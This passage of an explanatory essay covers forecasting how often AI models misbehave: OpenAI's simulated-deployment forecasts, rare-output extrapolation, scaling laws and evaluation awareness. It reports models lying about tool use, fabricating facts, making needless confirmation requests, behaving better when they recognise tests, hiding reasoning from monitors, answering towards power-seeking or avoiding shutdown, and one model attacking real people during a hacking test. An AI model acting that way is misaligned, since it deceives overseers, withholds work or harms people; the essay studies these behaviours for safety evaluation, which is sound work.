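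| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

All these limits are worst cases, because they cover every world model that fits the data and don't weigh some as more likely than others. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation. If we had good reason to think that training produces simple world models much more often than complicated ones, we might predict the AI's choice with high probability even when we can't prove it. But the evidence for that would have to come from something other than the AI's behaviour in the original environment, because all the models that fit the data predict the same behaviour there.

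The results also apply to an observer who only watches the AI. A developer can put a copy of the AI in a simulated hospital where every patient takes the second drug and see which treatment it picks. This test is informative as long as the AI behaves the same way in the simulation as with real patients. The developer could also ask the AI what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues doubt that its answer would always match its actions.

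Their framework also has no feedback loops, in which the results of one decision change the conditions for the next. This is a serious gap for a coding agent, because each command changes the disk that the agent reads next. Some agents may also not weigh utility at all for certain actions. If training had taught the coding agent never to delete a file without a backup, however useful the deletion seemed, an observer could rule out deletions that these limits allow. The observer would first have to establish that the agent had learned that rule, and not a similar one that also fits all the cases so far.

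## How well can the frequency of misbehaviour be forecast before release?

Hayek thought statistics were of little use for studying organised systems, except when we have many of them and count each as a single unit. A doctor who can't explain how one patient's body will react to a drug can still count how many patients recover. Likewise, a developer can treat each conversation with a language model as one unit and count how many contain misbehaviour, without explaining what happens inside the model.

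The result is a good forecast only if the conversations resemble those that will take place after release. Most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, produced hateful content for 5.7 per cent of the prompts in one such test, but in only 0.039 per cent of its replies to ordinary ChatGPT users. Both figures can be correct, because a rate belongs to a model together with a distribution of inputs. If P(s) is the share of situations of type s, and r(s) is how often the model misbehaves in them, the overall rate is

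r = Σ_s P(s) r(s).

Suppose the coding agent deletes something the user wanted in 0.1 per cent of ordinary clean-up tasks, but in 5 per cent of tasks where a folder has a misleading name. If 1 per cent of tasks involve such a folder, the overall rate is about 0.15 per cent. If that share rises to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises to 0.59 per cent, even though the agent behaves as before in each type of task.

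### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers have tried to get the distribution right by borrowing it from an earlier model's users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations where a user had just sent a message to the current model. Keep everything up to that message and discard the rest.
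2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Settle the list of misbehaviours and write grading instructions for each, which another language model applies. The share of replies that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

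The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it does not include how the user would have responded to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results cover ordinary chat. The grader checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

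For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts, which means putting them on public record before seeing the outcome. It also registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.
- It would forecast them better than estimates based on OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
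- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the results, but not made entirely before release. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

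### What the forecasts got right

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. Across three releases, rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts tests did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were for extremism, where no model had produced any violations in the tests, so they forecast no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

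The simulation also produced numerical forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 of these forecasts, 20 for each of three models. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

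A correlation of 0.91 is only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts roughly 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew from earlier models roughly how common each misbehaviour was could have made forecasts with a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat the previous model's rates.

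### What they got wrong

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, next to the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
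| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation correctly forecast a change that someone relying on the old rates would have missed. In the last three, it forecast a fall, but the rate rose. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

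Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. To compare the two, the researchers gave each forecast rate p a penalty based on how improbable it made the observed count. With K cases among N replies, the penalty per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test of the first hypothesis gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. The data therefore don't support the hypothesis. Most of the difference in average penalty comes from calculator hacking, and without that category the averages would have been almost equal.

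Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, where accuracy matters more. It was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer can't know before release which categories will be in which group. The comparison also favours the simulation, because using the old rates means forecasting no change, and that forecast will do badly on categories selected for having changed.

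The evidence for the second hypothesis is better but still modest. The simulation initially beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006), but an error had made those estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it changed the result to 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

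The audit for new behaviours found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as the third hypothesis predicted. The researchers also found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared with GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single case of a relatively common behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations that had taken place with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers messages sent to GPT-5.4, and r(5.4) the rate observed in real use. Then

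r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of an imperfect simulation. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed the software. The failure on calculator hacking therefore looks more like an engineering fault than a limit on what can be forecast, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that.

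The old conversations caused smaller errors partly because ChatGPT's users changed little between the two models. Williams and colleagues warn that this might not hold if a new model could do something very different from the old one. For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. More recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts.

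The forecasts were less accurate when they were based on older public conversations. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers had three of the newer models reply to 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons. An outside auditor without access to OpenAI's records could therefore make rough forecasts for chat.

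Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have to respond realistically without giving an untested model access to live systems. The team used a second language model to generate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, the team gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

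Another model then had to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with them. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the sessions made with the aids look real, at least to that model. However, the employees' sessions are probably not typical of how customers use agents.

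### What no failures in 300,000 trials can tell us

All the misbehaviours in the table occurred often enough to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and some failures would be unacceptable at much lower rates.

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, all drawn from the situations in which people will use the model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

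(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model doesn't fail in *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. With no failures in 300,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 100,000, a rate that would produce 10,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show it. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

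The limit also depends on the trials being independent and on the grader detecting failures. Running 300 requests 1,000 times each gives 300,000 results, but these are weak evidence about requests outside the 300. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 1 in 50,000.

The threshold in the third hypothesis, about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies, comes from a stricter version of this calculation. With around 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new behaviours. A behaviour at the threshold would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The chance of missing at least one of 10 such behaviours is therefore at most 5 per cent.

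Simulating more conversations improves the forecast only slowly. In a simulation of a million conversations, a failure that happens once in 10 million has about a 1 in 10 chance of appearing. The researchers suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimate to account for the extra ones. This works only if someone already has an idea of which conversations those are.

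### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats all trials without misbehaviour alike. But a model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying or a 1 in a billion chance, and knowing which is useful for forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model's reply to a given request contains the unwanted behaviour. They call this the request's *elicitation probability*.

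Researchers can estimate how often a model misbehaves by asking it for many replies and counting the bad ones. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can instead multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's tokens. This takes a single run and can measure even very small probabilities.

The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, since even one request that reliably gets a bad reply is a serious problem. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score

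ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is a request's elicitation probability. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

−ln n = aψ_n + b,

and converting the score back into a probability gives

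−ln p_n = C n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose a test with 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of the table. Between those rows, −ln p halves as n grows tenfold, and the last two rows assume that this continues.

| Share of requests | −ln p | Chance of a bad reply |
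| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

The developer has probably seen no bad replies, but can forecast that one request in 100,000 will get a bad reply about 14 per cent of the time.

Many small risks can also add up. If n people each send one request, and request i has probability pᵢ of getting a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). For a million requests that each have a one in a million chance of a bad reply, this is about 63 per cent.

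Jones and colleagues tested the method on four of Anthropic's models from 2024, including two without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

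Across the broader set of tests, 72 per cent of forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes such errors less serious. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time and so would have falsely reassured developers more often.

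An exact sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked each reply for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst request would get a bad reply more than half the time.

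The researchers also tested the method on choices that arguments about instrumental convergence predict. A model received 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most for forecasting, where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

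There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the method. Since it uses only ten scores, a slightly different sample can change the forecast a lot. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would require a factor of a million. Nobody has checked the method at that scale, though Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

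Extrapolating from milder near misses to the rarest failures is reliable only if both have the same causes. Suppose a coding agent has a small tendency to delete folders whose purpose is unclear, and that this tendency varies between tasks. A sample of ordinary tasks will include some where a deletion was fairly likely, and these are useful evidence about worse ones. But if the agent deletes everything only when it meets one particular folder name, tasks without that name may give no warning. Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's internal calculations, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) does for small models.

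### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are unrepresentative and will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real and 0.1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, its measured rate will be

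0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.11 per cent.

If it mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, its rate in use will be

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.96 per cent,

nearly nine times as high. The rule of three cannot correct this, because even 300,000 clean runs would limit only the failure rate in tasks that look like tests to the model.

To measure how recognisable their tests were, Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of records from the traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of records from simulated deployment. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

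A model that can answer that question may not reason about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. In tests for scheming, where a model might secretly work against its users or developers, 26.8 per cent of records contained explicit reasoning that the task was an alignment test, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers would judge the work, appeared in 61.9 per cent of the scheming tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

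These searches miss anything that the model doesn't write down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. According to a news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from at most 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could probably also recognise a test without mentioning it.

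Graders have the same difficulty with misbehaviour itself. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on written reasoning, for instance to show that the model knew a claim was false. If models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate of misbehaviour may fall even though the behaviour stays just as common.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may know that it is being tested and still behave as usual, and the effect of knowing seems to differ greatly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.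 The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings tentative.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose had the opposite effect. So a model's guess about what the testers want may matter more than whether it has noticed the test, and a developer can't assume that test results err in one known direction.

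A model may also behave badly because it thinks it is in a simulation. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI later recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, and the researchers advise testers not to dismiss misconduct on the grounds that the model seemed to think nothing was real.

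Simulated deployment uses messages from real users, so it avoids many of the clues that let a model recognise a traditional test. But it can't easily provide realistic versions of rare and dangerous situations, which earlier users may never have been in. Testers often have to invent these situations, and a model may recognise them as tests because they are invented.

A developer can estimate the effect of test awareness by running the same tasks with and without a hint that they are tests, as peralice did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not published enough on this. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. That figure measures how often awareness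 mattered, but not whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Comparing runs with and without a hint works best if the model doesn't suspect a test when there is no hint, but runs without that suspicion are becoming hard to find. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model is already suspicious in nearly every run, adding a hint may change little, even if the suspicion itself has a large effect on its behaviour.

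## Which regularities are stable enough to forecast the next model?

Simulating deployment and extrapolating from near misses both require a finished model. Developers would also like to know what a model will be like before they pay to train it. To predict this, they need a property that has changed regularly from smaller models to larger ones, and some reason to think the trend will continue. A model's average error at predicting text meets this requirement well and its test scores meet it only partly, while changes in its character have so far been very hard to foresee.

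### The loss of a larger model

Training lowers a number called the *loss*. If a model gives the actual next token a probability q, its loss on that token is −ln q, and its overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. At a loss of 1.5, that probability is about 22 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a relationship a *scaling law*. The usual form is a power law with a floor:

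L(C) = ε + A C^(−α).

C is the computing power used in training, and the other three numbers come from fitting the curve to small training runs. The floor, ε, is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the excess loss, and every tenfold increase in C shrinks it by the same percentage.

Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. If the floor is 1.00, the losses exceed it by 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the excess. A run with 10,000 times the computing power of the largest one adds four more tenfold increases, so its excess should be 1.28 × 0.8⁴, or 0.52, which gives a loss of 1.52.

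A power law without a floor fits the same three runs almost perfectly but leads to a different forecast:

| Computing power | Law with a floor | Law without a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.52 | 1.31 |

The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted both kinds of law to five small models from a public series, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and extended them to 12 billion. The law without a floor predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. On a test of predicting words in stories, adding a floor cut the average forecasting error from about 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one version of the training data and 10 per cent for another.

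Small errors in α have only a modest effect on the forecast. If α is off by 0.01, extrapolating over a factor of 10,000 makes the predicted excess loss wrong by about 10 per cent (10,000^0.01 ≈ 1.10). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. In the plankton experiment, by contrast, errors grew exponentially with time.

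OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used this curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

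More recent tests have had mixed results. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five larger models with an average error of 0.26 per cent and a maximum of 0.66 per cent, but those models were trained on particle physics data, not text. For language models, *InfoLaw* (2026) found that a traditional scaling law overestimated performance at high computing power. A law that accounts for the quality and repetition of the training data gave better forecasts in the same study, for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

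Engineers also choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as how much each batch of text changes the weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings for each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned small run can look like evidence against a real trend.

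Even the two most influential studies of scaling disagreed about how to balance model size against training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been training large models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how the two groups counted parameters and tuned their small models. Both groups had found a smooth curve, but a developer who relied on the wrong one would have chosen the wrong model size for the amount of data.

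Nguyen lists scaling as one of several regularities of deep learning that support predictions only within closely related settings. Nguyen contrasts these with gravity, which follows the same law on Earth as it does for the Moon. A developer who changes the data or the training method may need to fit the scaling curve again.

### Why smooth loss can give sudden abilities

Most users care about whether a model can do a particular task, not about its loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that scaling laws often cannot predict performance on particular tasks. It defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters,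 and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p²⁰:

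| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
| --- | --- |
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

The first column rises steadily, while the second seems to jump suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

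This explains many sudden jumps well, but makes them only somewhat easier to forecast. A user who needs a correct sum gets little benefit from a nearly correct one, so the score in the second column is often the one that matters. Forecasting it requires a very accurate forecast of the first column. If a developer expects each token to be right 97 per cent of the time and the true figure is 99 per cent, the developer will forecast a score of 54 per cent when the real one is 82 per cent.

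OpenAI had some success with this approach. Its GPT-4 report describes a forecast of how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The company fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of the success rate, and the forecast was accurate for most of the problems. But the report also describes a task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, while GPT-4 did very well. The task was to judge whether a bet that turned out badly had been wise given the odds at the time.

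Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common such surprises are by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) had scores that followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the others, scores declined, went up and then down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a curve, or had no trend.

The results also depended on details that seem minor. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one project but went up and down in another that used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

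The figure of 39 per cent probably understates what a good forecaster could do. The analysis counts a task as irregular if its score jumps, even if a different curve would have predicted the jump. In one case, the researchers saw no trend at first because the models were too similar in loss, but one appeared when they looked at a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho themselves say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. But according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), extrapolating task scores is still hard even with carefully chosen scoring rules.

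Two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ, according to a 2025 finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for models that see the same text repeatedly or in paraphrase. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what score either will get. The finding covers only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and not the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

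### Which questions will a model get right?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argued for predicting success case by case instead of relying on averages, and some of the same researchers have since built a system that does this for questions put to language models.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes questions by what answering them demands. Its 18 scales cover branches of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and complications such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on every scale.

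The researchers gave the questions to 15 models and worked out each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 in logic and a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and the forecaster can say why. To make the forecasts, they trained a separate program on the ratings and on each model's record of successes and failures.

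The forecasts' score is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The program's forecasts scored 84 per cent for questions like those it had learned from, 81 per cent for new kinds of task and 75 per cent for entirely new tests. A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar questions, but its scores dropped much more on unfamiliar ones.

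The study has since appeared in *Nature*. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, gives the method's accuracy as about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. In the original study, the 0.88 for GPT-4o is the chance that the method ranks a success above a failure on familiar kinds of questions, not the share of forecasts that were correct.

These forecasts are about new questions for an existing model. To forecast the next model, the developer would have to test it first or predict its 18 abilities from those of earlier models. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that a coding agent's ability is roughly the sum of two numbers, one for the language model and one for the software that runs it in a loop. Adding these numbers can forecast how well an untried combination will perform. But each part must already have been tested in some other combination, and the researchers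 warn that the sum may fail as developers train models for particular software.

### Right once and right every time

A model that can answer a question may still fail on the next attempt, or when someone changes the wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with questions most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and gave them to 18 recent models.

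The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When given four versions of each question and four tries at each version, they got all 16 answers right 86 per cent of the time on average.

If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got at least one of four tries right on 97.9 per cent of questions and all four on 97.5 per cent, so nearly all its errors were on questions it missed on all four tries. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed and the rest from questions it sometimes missed.

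The clustering is less useful to a forecaster than it might be, because it is mostly limited to exact wordings. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three, yet different companies' models often failed the same version. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with one version and gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, while all the models together gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three versions. So it is reasonable to guess that the next model will fail a question that today's models fail, but success on one wording is weak evidence about another.

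People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide too. The types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had particular trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong, so the failure rates are not typical of everyday use. The test is better evidence about how errors are distributed than about how common they are. The researchers also did not test whether people answer all four versions consistently.

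### Consistent errors and random ones

Whether a model repeats its errors matters for safety as well as accuracy. A model that makes the same harmful choice every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, and one trial is enough to predict its choice in the next. If the choice varies from run to run, even a complete record of earlier runs gives only the probability of each choice in the next run.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

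error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose one coding agent always deletes two files that the user wanted, while another deletes four in a quarter of its runs and none in the rest. The average squared error is 4 for both. The first agent's error is all bias. The second deletes one wanted file on average, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second.

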